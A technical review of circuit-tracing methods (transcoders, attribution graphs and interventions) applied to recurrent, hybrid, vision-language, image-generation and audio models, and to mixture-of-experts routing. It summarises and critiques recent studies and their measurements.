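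The scores were tested by altering input tokens in order of relevance, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and measuring how the model's output changed. A larger difference between the two orders means a better ranking. The table gives this difference with each rule removed in turn, for a language model on film reviews and a vision model on photographs.

| Rules in use | Film reviews | Photographs |
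|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gated-product rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-update rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing A, B and C matters far more than the other two rules. On short medical biographies, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba scored 7.083 with all the rules, 5.326 with a method based on Ali and colleagues' hidden attention, and −1.434 with ordinary derivatives. The altered inputs ran through the normal model, which recomputes its gates, so the ranking holds even when the gates can change. But ranking input words is easier than tracing features from layer to layer, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are correct.

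Young tested something closer to an edge. Each token in a gated delta layer adds one matrix, the product of a value and a key, to the state. WriteSAE is a sparse autoencoder for that state. Each of its features, which Young calls atoms, is also the product of two vectors, a value part p and a key part r. An atom needs 256 parameters, where an unrestricted matrix would need 16,384. If a researcher adds a small multiple ε of an atom to the state, the predicted change in a token's logit at a later position t is

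Δ ≈ ε × G × (r · q_t) × (p · u)

where G is the product of the forget gates between the write and the read, and u is the token's output vector. This is a frozen edge that ignores erasure. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, across the eight atoms tested, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes at the median. The fit was best when later keys were nearly perpendicular to the one written. In the three-token example, the formula would give token 1 a weight of 0.64, twice the true value, because token 2 reused its key.

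The result is good evidence for the value path, but the experiment changes the state directly. A feature in the residual stream also changes the gates, keys and queries that the layer computes from the stream, so the experiment can't measure how much of a feature's effect passes through them.

Young also replaced the model's own write with the best-matching atom and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the atom kept the final prediction closer to the original than deleting the write did, though beating deletion is a weak test. Measured by the median, the atom shifted the prediction 37% as far as deletion did in layer 9, but about 70% as far in layers 1 and 17.

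Changing what the layer writes can still steer the model. When Young wrote a chosen direction into three consecutive positions at three times the usual strength, the share of continuations containing words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th rose from a third to 100%.

The main doubt is whether the method works in larger models. The typical cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest real write fell from 0.262 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 0.152 in the 4-billion version and 0.085 in the 27-billion version. The replacement test on the 4-billion model gave results no better than chance. In Mamba-2, replacing writes with atoms worked better than deleting them at 88.1% of positions, but the logit formula failed. Retraining the autoencoder from another random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the atoms, so two groups that trained their own autoencoders would draw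 graphs with different nodes.

### Whether recurrent models have familiar features

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) trained residual-stream autoencoders with 24,576 features each on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and on Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, the paper searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most with that feature's over a million tokens.

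Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba. The average was 0.76 when matching against a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and 0.81 when matching against a second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random seed. Mamba had an advantage because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each search covered twice as many candidates. The matches near 1 were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

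A later paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), makes a much stronger claim on weaker evidence. It compares one middle layer of the same Mamba model with one of Pythia-70M and reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. It measures overlap as the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does, and counts any overlap above 0.35 as strong. The highest overlap in the study is 0.41, so even the best-matched pair fires together on only 41% of the tokens where either feature fires.

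Nagaraj and colleagues chose their threshold from the range they observed and left a baseline from random pairs to future work. That baseline could change the conclusion, because two unrelated features that each fire on 55% of tokens would have an overlap of 0.38 by chance. One Mamba feature covered several unrelated formatting patterns, while its closest Pythia match covered one. The researchers attribute this difference to Mamba's limited state, but it could also come from dictionary size, which was 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

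Wang and colleagues' result is the better reason to expect interpretable nodes in a recurrent model's graph. But the result comes from small models, and similar nodes don't imply similar edges.

### Steps that happen inside one layer

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found a difference in the edges. They trained small models from scratch to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer 3. They corrupted the key in the prompt, which stopped the model from answering correctly, and then restored the original vector at one position between the first and second layers. The table shows the probability of the right answer for models of width 256.

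| Model | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, the first layer marks the "3" as the value that follows "C", and the second layer uses that mark to find it. In Mamba and DeltaNet (the gated delta rule without the forget gate), the first layer does both steps, so the result is already at the final position when the second layer starts.

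Nodes in a graph sit between layers. A graph of the attention model could include a feature for "the value after C" on the token "3". A graph of the Mamba model would have an edge straight from the pair to the answer and would not show the association, because it forms inside a layer.

Arora and colleagues traced Mamba's association step to the short convolution. Mamba failed the task without it, and a convolution reaching back one token was enough to restore most of its performance. Wang and colleagues had seen a related effect in pretrained Mamba, which often writes a token's information into the state at the next position. The gates that control whether a fact enters the state may therefore belong to the token after it, so a researcher looking for the cause of a weak edge should check both tokens.

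The architecture alone doesn't determine the pattern. On a harder task, where a key and its value may not be adjacent, Mamba models without the convolution learned the same two-step method as attention.

### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

Hybrid models keep some ordinary attention layers, so they can split recall between those and their recurrent layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, IBM's hybrid family, a dictionary of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, recall first appears at attention layer 19, and the three recurrent layers just before it determine which entry it reads. When the researchers copied those three layers' output at the final position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model gave the value for the first key in 99% of pairs. Copying the output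 of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

Removing the three layers cut the attention on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. The 9-billion-parameter model still answered correctly, because later attention layers made up for the loss. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell to 0.13.

Further tests showed that the recurrent layers mainly determine the attention layer's query, which a frozen attention pattern discards. In a standard attribution graph of this prompt, the strong edge would run from "wood" to the answer, and the graph would not show the recurrent layers' role in directing attention to "wood". QK attribution could show this role if a researcher traced the edges into the query-side features back through the frozen recurrence to "mango" in the question.

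*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division on a harder task. The model reads a story in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and is then asked where the ball is. It must work out "Alice" before it can look up "garden". By moving internal states between stories, the researchers showed that recurrent layers carry "Alice" to an attention layer, which turns it into the place. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that conversion on the main task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that mix tokens use attention.

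Recurrent layers sometimes retrieve facts too. In several hybrids, Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the state of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Other hybrids showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. A graph of a hybrid therefore needs edges through the recurrent values as well as the queries.

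### What a graph of a hybrid still lacks

Transcoders can be trained on the feed-forward layers of a hybrid model, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with the expert layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But they don't explain how their neuron graphs treat the model's recurrent layers, and the RelP rules they cite for attention and gated neurons don't cover a state update.

The treatment of the recurrent layers would change the graphs considerably. Freezing the gates gives contributions that sum correctly. Ordinary derivatives would also credit the features that set the gates, and the results for Mamba suggest that this can ruin an attribution. Blocking the recurrent layers would leave only 10 of the model's 40 layers to carry information between tokens. The measurements of how influence concentrates in a few experts don't depend on this choice, because they come from Gemma 4, which has no recurrent layers.

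Apart from this work, an arXiv search found no transcoders or attribution graphs for hybrid models, which also include Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H, Jamba, Granite 4.0-H and Falcon-H1. The largest gap is the lack of a sparse substitute for the recurrent layer itself, comparable to Lorsa for attention. WriteSAE comes closest, but it reconstructs the state from the state, whereas a substitute would have to predict from the residual stream what each token writes to the state and what each later token reads from it.

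A simpler graph could take its nodes from Qwen-Scope's existing autoencoders for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and its edges between adjacent layers from the model's frozen α, β, keys and queries. Nobody has reported whether such a graph would be readable or how much of it would trace back to error nodes.

Developers also make hybrids by converting a finished transformer. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes choosing a fixed number of layers to keep full attention, giving the rest linear attention, and training the model further to recover its performance. A researcher could get a matched comparison by tracing the same prompt before and after the conversion. Running each intervention on the converted model twice, once with the gates held constant and once with them recomputed, would measure how much of a feature's effect comes from changing what the model forgets.

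## Image and audio tokens

A word enters a language model as a fixed vector from a lookup table, so the lowest row of a text graph consists of readable words. A separate neural network produces the vectors for a photograph or a recording. Circuit tracing can use those vectors as input nodes with the same equations, but they are harder to interpret than words, and there are far more of them.

### How pictures and sounds become tokens

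Many multimodal models, which accept more than text, are language models with an encoder attached. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a sound into a series of vectors. A small learned map, the projection, then converts each vector to the width of the residual stream:

x_p = P(G_p(input))

G_p is the encoder's output at position p, and P is the projection. The projected vectors are placed in the same sequence as the words, and the same attention and feed-forward layers process both.

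Google's Gemma 3 4B uses an image encoder called SigLIP. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the model resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. It then pools the encoder's output into 256 image tokens, so each token corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels.

Some models add image information at later layers as well as at the input. *Through the LENS* (2026) contrasts LLaVA-1.5, which inserts the projected vectors at the input, with Qwen3-VL, which also feeds visual features into several early layers. A graph of Qwen3-VL would need extra input nodes at those layers. These nodes are easy to include because each is a constant vector added to the residual stream.

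Sound goes through similar steps, which *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) describes for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper converts 30 seconds of audio into 3,000 frames of 10 milliseconds, each recording the energy in 80 frequency bands. A convolution halves these to 1,500 positions, which a transformer encoder processes. Unless a later step merges some positions, 30 seconds of speech takes up as much of a prompt as a long article.

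Some developers instead train one model on text, images and sound from the start. In one such design, a network replaces each image patch with the closest entry in a fixed list of codes, and each code has its own embedding, as a word does. This would make input nodes easier to study, since a researcher could gather the images that contain a given code and look for what they share. The graph would still leave out the network that picked the code.

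### What changes at the bottom of a graph

An image token's edge to a feature t has the same form as a word's, x_pᵀ J e_t, but x_p is already the result of a long computation in the image encoder. If a graph shows a patch contributing directly to a "planet" feature, the encoder may have recognised the planet, or it may have passed on a round orange shape that the language model then recognised. Since the encoder's attention mixes information across the whole image, a token's vector may also depend on regions far from its own patch.

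Image patches also have no word to label them. Yang and colleagues instead draw a heat map for each image token. In each of the encoder's last few layers, they average the attention patterns of the most focused heads and add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream. They then multiply the resulting matrices together. The map shows which parts of the image the token could have drawn on, but it doesn't account for what the heads copied or what the feed-forward layers did. Because the map is computed for the token, two features that fire on the same token get the same map. Yang and colleagues report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

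Images also make the graph much larger. The transcoders keep up to 48 active features per layer and position, and the model has 34 layers, so an image that takes up 256 positions can add 256 × 34 × 48 = 417,792 feature nodes. A ten-token question can add about 16,000. The software keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes, less than 2% of the total.

Gemma 3 also lets every image token attend to every other one, including later ones, so edges can run from a patch to an earlier one in the sequence. The graph still has no loops, because edges only go from lower layers to higher ones. In text, the ban on backward edges between positions roughly halves the number of possible edges, but it doesn't apply between image tokens.

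Comparing an image with a word is difficult because the image's contribution is split across many patches. Suppose an image contributes 1.0 to a feature, spread evenly over 100 patches, and one word contributes 0.3. The image contributes more than three times as much as the word, but the word's node looks 30 times as important as any single patch, so pruning may remove the patches first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports a related bias in a method that scores how strongly one token influences another. Applying the same scores directly to images and text gave misleading rankings, so the method calibrates the two before combining them.

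Researchers may be able to leave out image nodes in the lowest layers, where image features may be active without mattering much to the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) tested what happens when image vectors skip the first layers of a language model. On average, the models kept more than 90% of their normal performance when the image vectors skipped six layers, and performance fell to chance only when the vectors skipped about half the network. Skipping layers hurt performance far more for text.

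### Dictionaries trained on text

Most public transcoders and autoencoders were trained only on text and may fit image positions poorly. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied text-trained autoencoders to image tokens in models built on Gemma 2 and Llama. In the early layers of the Gemma models, reconstruction error was high and unusually many features were active. Image tokens began to look like text only in the last layers of the Gemma models, and they never did in the Llama model. In a graph, poor reconstruction would move the image's influence into error nodes.

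The same study remedied this by training the image side of the model to produce vectors that suit the text autoencoder. With this change, the reconstruction error on image tokens matched the error on text from the first layer onward. But the explanation then applies to a model that was altered to make it easier to explain.

A text dictionary can still be useful on images. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) ran activations from PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, through autoencoders made for Gemma, and used the features to classify photographs of objects, Indian food and flowers. The approach worked well in a preliminary test. The two findings are compatible because telling a rose from a tulip takes only a few features that respond differently to them, whereas a graph needs features that add up to most of the layer's output.

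The other option is to train the dictionary on both kinds of token. *Line of Sight* (2025) did this for residual-stream autoencoders at five middle layers, using 1.5 billion tokens, and stresses the need to balance image and text tokens. Yang and colleagues also trained their transcoders on both, and the unexplained variance was lower in every layer than with text-only training, with the largest gap in the middle layers. However, they scored each version on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how badly a text-trained transcoder handles images. The mixed version could score better simply because neighbouring image patches are similar and therefore easy to reconstruct.

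### Tracing Gemma 3 on images

Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first to trace circuits in a vision-language model. They trained a transcoder for each feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 163,840 features per layer. The training set had 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers, so at most 16% of the training positions were image tokens. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

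Yang and colleagues then extended the open-source circuit-tracer to handle images. Each graph explains up to ten likely next tokens and takes about 20 minutes on one H100. Labelling the features takes far longer, because computing which images and texts activate about 1,000 of them takes 20 hours on an H100. This is partly because one image takes up 256 tokens and may be no more informative about a feature than a single word. They therefore look up only the features that appear in a given graph, usually fewer than 2,000. Adding 20 to 100 hand-picked images similar to the one under study, such as 30 pictures of sea otters, made the features much easier to name.

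People then grouped the features and drew the final circuits by hand. Four cases show what they found.

- **Mars.** Given a photograph of the planet, a general "planet" feature fed more specific ones, which led to a feature for both the word and the appearance of Mars. That feature contributed most to the output. Features for rockets and space shuttles also came on, although the image contained neither.
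- **Sea otter.** The image also activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. Another feature responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, and a third to the Pacific coast where sea otters live.
- **Addition.** Given a picture of an unfinished sum, lower layers had features for ranges of digits and for groups of three objects. Features for mathematical operations appeared higher up.
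- **Six fingers.** Asked how many fingers a six-fingered hand has, the model answered five. The graph ran from the image through features for hands and for the number 5 to the answer, and contained no feature for six. The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7.

In the last case, Yang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP didn't represent the sixth finger clearly, but the language model may instead have failed to use a clear signal. The graph can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't trace the image encoder. A simple classifier trained to read the number of fingers from the 256 image tokens could help. If it succeeded, the fault would lie in the language model.

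To test the Mars circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a photograph of Mars. They suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on Earth features taken from a graph of an Earth photograph. Later features and the answer changed to Earth. This resembles the test that changed Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was done on a version of Gemma in which transcoders replace the feed-forward layers. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model, which is a stricter test. Yang and colleagues judged the effects by inspection and report no success rates, replacement scores or completeness scores.

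The choice of groups and labels also depends on a few people's judgement. In the addition case, the researchers couldn't always distinguish features that help compute the answer from features that represent it. Near-duplicate visual features often fired together, which they attribute to using a separate transcoder for each layer. Some of the cases are plausible interpretations of a graph, and nobody has yet tried to disprove them.

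### Visual grounding and invented answers

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, took more measurements of the same model. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders with 40,960 features for every layer, first on 200 million text tokens and then on 300 million tokens of images and text. Both reconstructed the feed-forward output about equally well, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained.

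Their main test asked which patches led the model to write a given word in a caption. The score for a patch adds up, over layers and features,

fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇y)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ its decoder vector and ∇y the derivative of the word's logit with respect to the feed-forward output. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much the word's probability fell. In the examples they show, it fell further for patches that the transcoders picked, and these patches also matched the word better to the eye. Damianos and colleagues conclude that transcoders describe the model's computation more faithfully.

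The gap between the two methods may not be real. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same output, so Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ is nearly the same vector in both cases, apart from a constant. If the score is a plain sum and the derivatives come from the original model, the two methods should rank patches almost identically. Any differences would then come mostly from reconstruction errors and the constants, not from a transcoder's ability to connect one layer with the next. Averaging over many captions, with random patches as a baseline, would show whether the gap is real.

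A control test paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs. Removing the top-scoring patches barely changed the answer, and the graphs had almost no connections from image tokens to the output. The test is a useful check because a method that credited the photograph would be unreliable, but it doesn't compare transcoders with autoencoders.

The researchers also asked whether a graph's shape reveals a hallucination, meaning an answer that the image doesn't support. They used 150 answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark, of which GPT-5 judged 100 hallucinated and 50 correct. The table gives the averages of five graph properties.

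| Property | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes along a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers that a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance in tokens from start to end of a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Entropy is higher when many features share the activity. Only the last three differences were statistically significant. A simple classifier that used all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, so it would score a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one 68% of the time. The random baseline reached 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, so noise in a sample this small is not much smaller than the effect.

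Distance in tokens contributed most to the classifier, but longer questions and answers produce longer distances, so the classifier may have partly learned that hallucinated answers were shorter. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only length would show whether it did. Damianos and colleagues call the signal modest and don't claim to compete with ordinary hallucination detectors.

They also counted how many different words each feature fired on. Only 4 of the 40,960 features fired on a single word, about half fired on 21 to 100 words, and 45 fired on all 2,413. They conclude that the features are not monosemantic, but this is too strict a test, because a clean feature for dogs should fire on "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". The 45 features that fired on every word are a more serious problem, because they can appear in any graph and explain nothing specific.

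### Separate streams in an image generator

In Gemma, one transcoder per layer serves both words and image patches. The image generator FLUX.1 starts from noise and removes some of it in each of several steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 blocks have separate feed-forward layers for image and text tokens, which can read from each other only through attention. The next 38 blocks process them together.

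Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced the fast version of the model, which takes four steps. They trained one transcoder for each stream in blocks 0 to 15 and told it which denoising step it was looking at. A 512 × 512 image has 1,024 positions, and the prompt has 512. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, rather than the finished image, because there is no next word to explain. The edge from an earlier feature is

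A = z × (g ⊙ gate) · d

where z is the activation, d the decoder vector and g the derivative of the target's input. The gate is a vector that scales the layer's output. With attention patterns frozen, g flows from one stream to the other, so the graph has edges from text features to image features and back.

The model computes the gate partly from a summary of the whole prompt, but the graph treats the gate as constant, so it omits any effect the prompt has through the gate. Here even the prompt's text tokens are also outputs of a separate encoder that the graph does not trace.

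A graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before processing, and building it takes up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes. Mazur and colleagues sum each feature's contributions across its positions, which leaves about 1,000 nodes, though contributions of opposite sign can cancel. They then prune the image and text streams separately, so nodes from one never displace nodes from the other.

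They traced 20 image features at each step, and repeated this on two other generators. The table shows the share of attribution from the image stream and the share of edges that crossed between streams.

| Model | Image share, first step | Image share, last step | Crossing edges, first step | Crossing edges, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 10.1% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 22.1% | 93.9% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
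| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 8.5% | 63.9% | 21.5% | 12.4% |

The model thus relies on the prompt early and on the image later, as earlier work that did not use circuits had found. An intervention supports this. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

The graphs also helped find features that a researcher wouldn't find by looking for the strongest activations. On the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", some text features fire on the words "baseball bat". Others, for batters, gloves and hands, don't fire on those words but feed the bat feature in the graph. Suppressing this second group kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, leaving something like a plain wooden stick. Suppressing the features for the words themselves had this effect in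 27.1% of images, and more often replaced or removed the object. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which features the researchers had changed.

The most careful comparison used prompts that ask for an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign, which the model often draws in the usual red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, chosen in different ways, and again had the results labelled blind.

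| How they chose the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Strongest on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Strongest compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's choice produced the right colour more often than simple co-activation did, but the 5.4-point difference is not statistically significant. The graph's choice did less damage, although it destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry. The graph's lead was larger on the two other generators, where only a vision-language model was used to score the results.

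These are the best-controlled interventions in any of the multimodal studies. They were run on the real generator, except for the feed-forward layers that hosted the altered features. However, the graphs cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks. For image features, known features explain 46% of the target's input in a pruned graph and error nodes explain 30%, while for text features, known features explain 84%. The case studies came from a search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show what tracing can find but not how often it succeeds.

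### Speech and sound

Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph over audio tokens, and two arXiv searches found none. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on audio models and used interventions to find which parts of a speech-language model matter.

*AudioSAE* (2026) trained autoencoders on two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. Many speech-language models use an encoder like Whisper's, so this work covers a part of the network that vision graphs leave out. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses autoencoders to study Whisper's hallucinated text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) studies a language model that generates speech tokens and looks for features that change the emotion in the voice.

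Audio features are harder to label than text features. A researcher can skim 20 sentences in a minute but has to listen to 20 clips, and *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that audio-understanding models can't yet describe features as reliably as language models describe text features. *AR&D* (2026) tries to automate the labelling anyway. It trains an autoencoder on a layer of a speech-language model, finds the clips that activate each feature most and least, captions the top clips and summarises the captions into a label.

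The strongest circuit work examines how models respond when a recording and a text disagree. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it, such as "closed stations" and "open stations", and asked a question with two possible answers. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio. Ultravox favoured the text in either order.

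When every attention head and neuron was scored by an approximation to activation patching, the smallest set that preserved 80% of the model's behaviour contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. A person can't interpret circuits that large, and they are much less sparse than the circuit of a few hundred neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in Llama. The components that processed the recording and those that processed the text overlapped by about 1% in Qwen2-Audio and by more than 40% in Ultravox.

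Cho and colleagues then replaced each circuit's activations with their average values. The table gives the share of answers that followed the audio, averaged over four kinds of contradiction.

| Model | Nothing removed | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

They infer that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The result shows that the audio information survives, but it could also occur without suppression. Suppose the text adds 2 to the score of its answer and the audio adds 1 to the score of a different answer. The model gives the text's answer, and removing the text's contribution switches it to the audio's answer, although neither contribution affects the other. An attribution graph could distinguish this case from suppression, which would show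 up as negative edges from text features to audio features.

In a second intervention, Cho and colleagues copied the audio positions' activations from late layers into earlier ones. Across eight languages, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox, where 0.5 would mean no preference. They think this works partly because the copied activations are larger, so the gain may come as much from the activations' size as from their meaning. These experiments covered only the words in a recording, not tone of voice, emotion or the speaker's identity.

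Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) studied emotion, gender, language and animal sounds in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*. They replaced the recording with silence, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, and then restored the original activations of the text positions at one layer at a time. The share of the lost probability that this recovers shows how much audio information has reached the text by that layer.

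In the DeSTA models the share rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In two Qwen audio models it stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then jumped, while Voxtral recovered earliest. Restoring the final token alone had the largest effect in every model, so a graph of these tasks should have many edges from audio positions to the last position. Smaller effects appeared at the words that listed the options, such as "male, female". Explaining why these words drew on the audio would require QK attribution.

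### One feature for the word and the picture

Yang and colleagues found features that respond to both the appearance and the name of a thing only from about layer 20 of Gemma's 34 layers. Lower layers mostly had separate features for images and text. A feature that responds to both, like the one for Mars, isn't necessarily the model's concept of Mars independent of whether the input is an image or text, since it could respond to both for other reasons.

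A feature might respond to nearly everything, like the 45 universal features that Damianos and colleagues counted. It might also be polysemantic, responding to pictures of planets and to an unrelated group of words. Reading its strongest examples won't rule this out, because they may all be of one kind. The grouping of sea animals is ambiguous. Sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers share a word in their names, which suggests that the model's knowledge of words affects how it groups pictures. But they also share a habitat, so an underwater background could explain the grouping.

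Separate features don't prove separate concepts. A large enough dictionary can give the picture of Mars and the word "Mars" a feature each, even if the layer treats them alike. DifFRACT uses different transcoders for the text and image streams, so no feature can serve both. Its graphs instead connect a text feature for red to an image feature for red. This edge is arguably more informative than a shared feature, because it shows one feature influencing the other.

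Measures that don't use features have similar problems. Cho and colleagues compared each audio token with its closest match among the text tokens and found that audio and text vectors become more similar in later layers. Late-layer vectors may all share a large component, which would raise this score for any two passages, so a comparison with unrelated text is needed. They also found that the audio and text circuits overlap heavily, and can be swapped, at the positions of the question and the answer. If the question is written text in both cases, as the task suggests, much of that overlap comes from the model processing the same question text.

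Testing what the shared feature does would give better evidence. A researcher could take the Mars feature's activation from a text-only sentence about the planet and write it into the model while it processes a photograph of Earth. If the model then named Mars, and described its moons and colour when asked, the feature would play the same role for both inputs. The Earth and Mars experiment came close to this, but Yang and colleagues swapped features that both came from photographs.

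## Testing a circuit when an intervention changes the routing

Researchers test an attribution graph by changing a feature in the real model and checking whether later features and the answer respond as the edges predict. In a mixture-of-experts model, this change can make routers select different experts. Researchers compute the edges with the routing held constant, so they have to decide whether to hold it constant during the test too.

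### Two tests that can disagree

A fixed-routing test keeps the experts and routing weights that the model used on the original prompt, while in a re-routed test every router scores the experts again after the intervention.

In the three-expert example, A and B run, C narrowly misses selection, and a later feature receives an input of 1.269. Feature P supplies 0.50 of B's router score and 0.10 of C's. Suppose P also weakly inhibits a neuron inside B, so that B's output along the later feature's direction is 2 with P and 2.5 without it. B's weight is 0.269, so P's edge to the later feature is 0.269 × (−0.5) = −0.13. The table shows the effect of removing P.

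| Held fixed | Experts that run | Weights | Later feature's input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and weights | A and B | 0.731, 0.269 | 1.403 | +0.134 |
| Experts only | A and B | 0.818, 0.182 | 1.274 | +0.005 |
| Nothing | A and C | 0.760, 0.240 | 0.279 | −0.990 |

When everything is held fixed, the input to the later feature rises, which confirms the negative edge. When re-routing is allowed, C displaces B and the input falls by more than seven times the amount it rose, so P strongly supports the later feature.

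Both results are correct. The fixed-routing test measures P's direct effect along the path in the graph, with A and B running. The re-routed test measures P's effect in the real model, including its effect on which experts run, so it is the one needed to predict or steer the model. If an edge passes the fixed-routing test but fails the re-routed one, the edge is right but the explanation is incomplete, and adding an edge from P to the routing margin between B and C would complete it. If the edge fails the fixed-routing test, the graph itself is wrong, perhaps because a transcoder feature doesn't match the model.

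The middle row matters because researchers use "fixed" in both senses. Here, recomputing the weights cancels nearly all of P's direct effect.

### Constrained patching in an expert model

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs using constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, change a feature's contribution to the feed-forward outputs in that range, and otherwise keep those outputs at their recorded values. The feed-forward layers respond to the change only after the range ends. If the range includes layers that contain intermediate features, those features can't respond, and the effect on the answer shrinks. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

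Applying this procedure unchanged to an expert model would mix the two tests. Inside the range, the recorded outputs are kept regardless of which experts the routers would have chosen. After the range, the routers read the altered stream and may select other experts, while attention stays fixed. To treat routing as the method treats attention, a researcher would also have to impose the recorded experts and weights after the range. A full re-routed test should instead recompute both.

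Freezing routing is riskier than freezing attention, because an expert layer's output can jump when the selection changes. Ameisen and colleagues also often use strong interventions, setting a feature to the negative of its original activation. In the example, removing P moves the margin between B and C from 0.05 to −0.35, and reversing P moves it to −0.75. In a layer with more than a hundred unselected experts, more of them could be selected after the larger change.

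### How often the two tests differ

When Xu and colleagues replaced selected experts, fixing the later experts left the average size of the effect almost unchanged. With free routing, at least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the runs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% of those on Gemma 4 26B-A4B. For the same intervention, the fixed and free effects on the answer score differed by an average of 0.058 logits on Qwen and 0.123 on Gemma, which is 54% and 31% of the average effect under free routing. A fixed-routing test can therefore get the typical size right and still be substantially wrong for a particular intervention.

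These replacements swapped whole experts in two or three layers at once, which disturbs the model more than suppressing one feature usually would. We don't know how often an ordinary feature intervention changes the routing.

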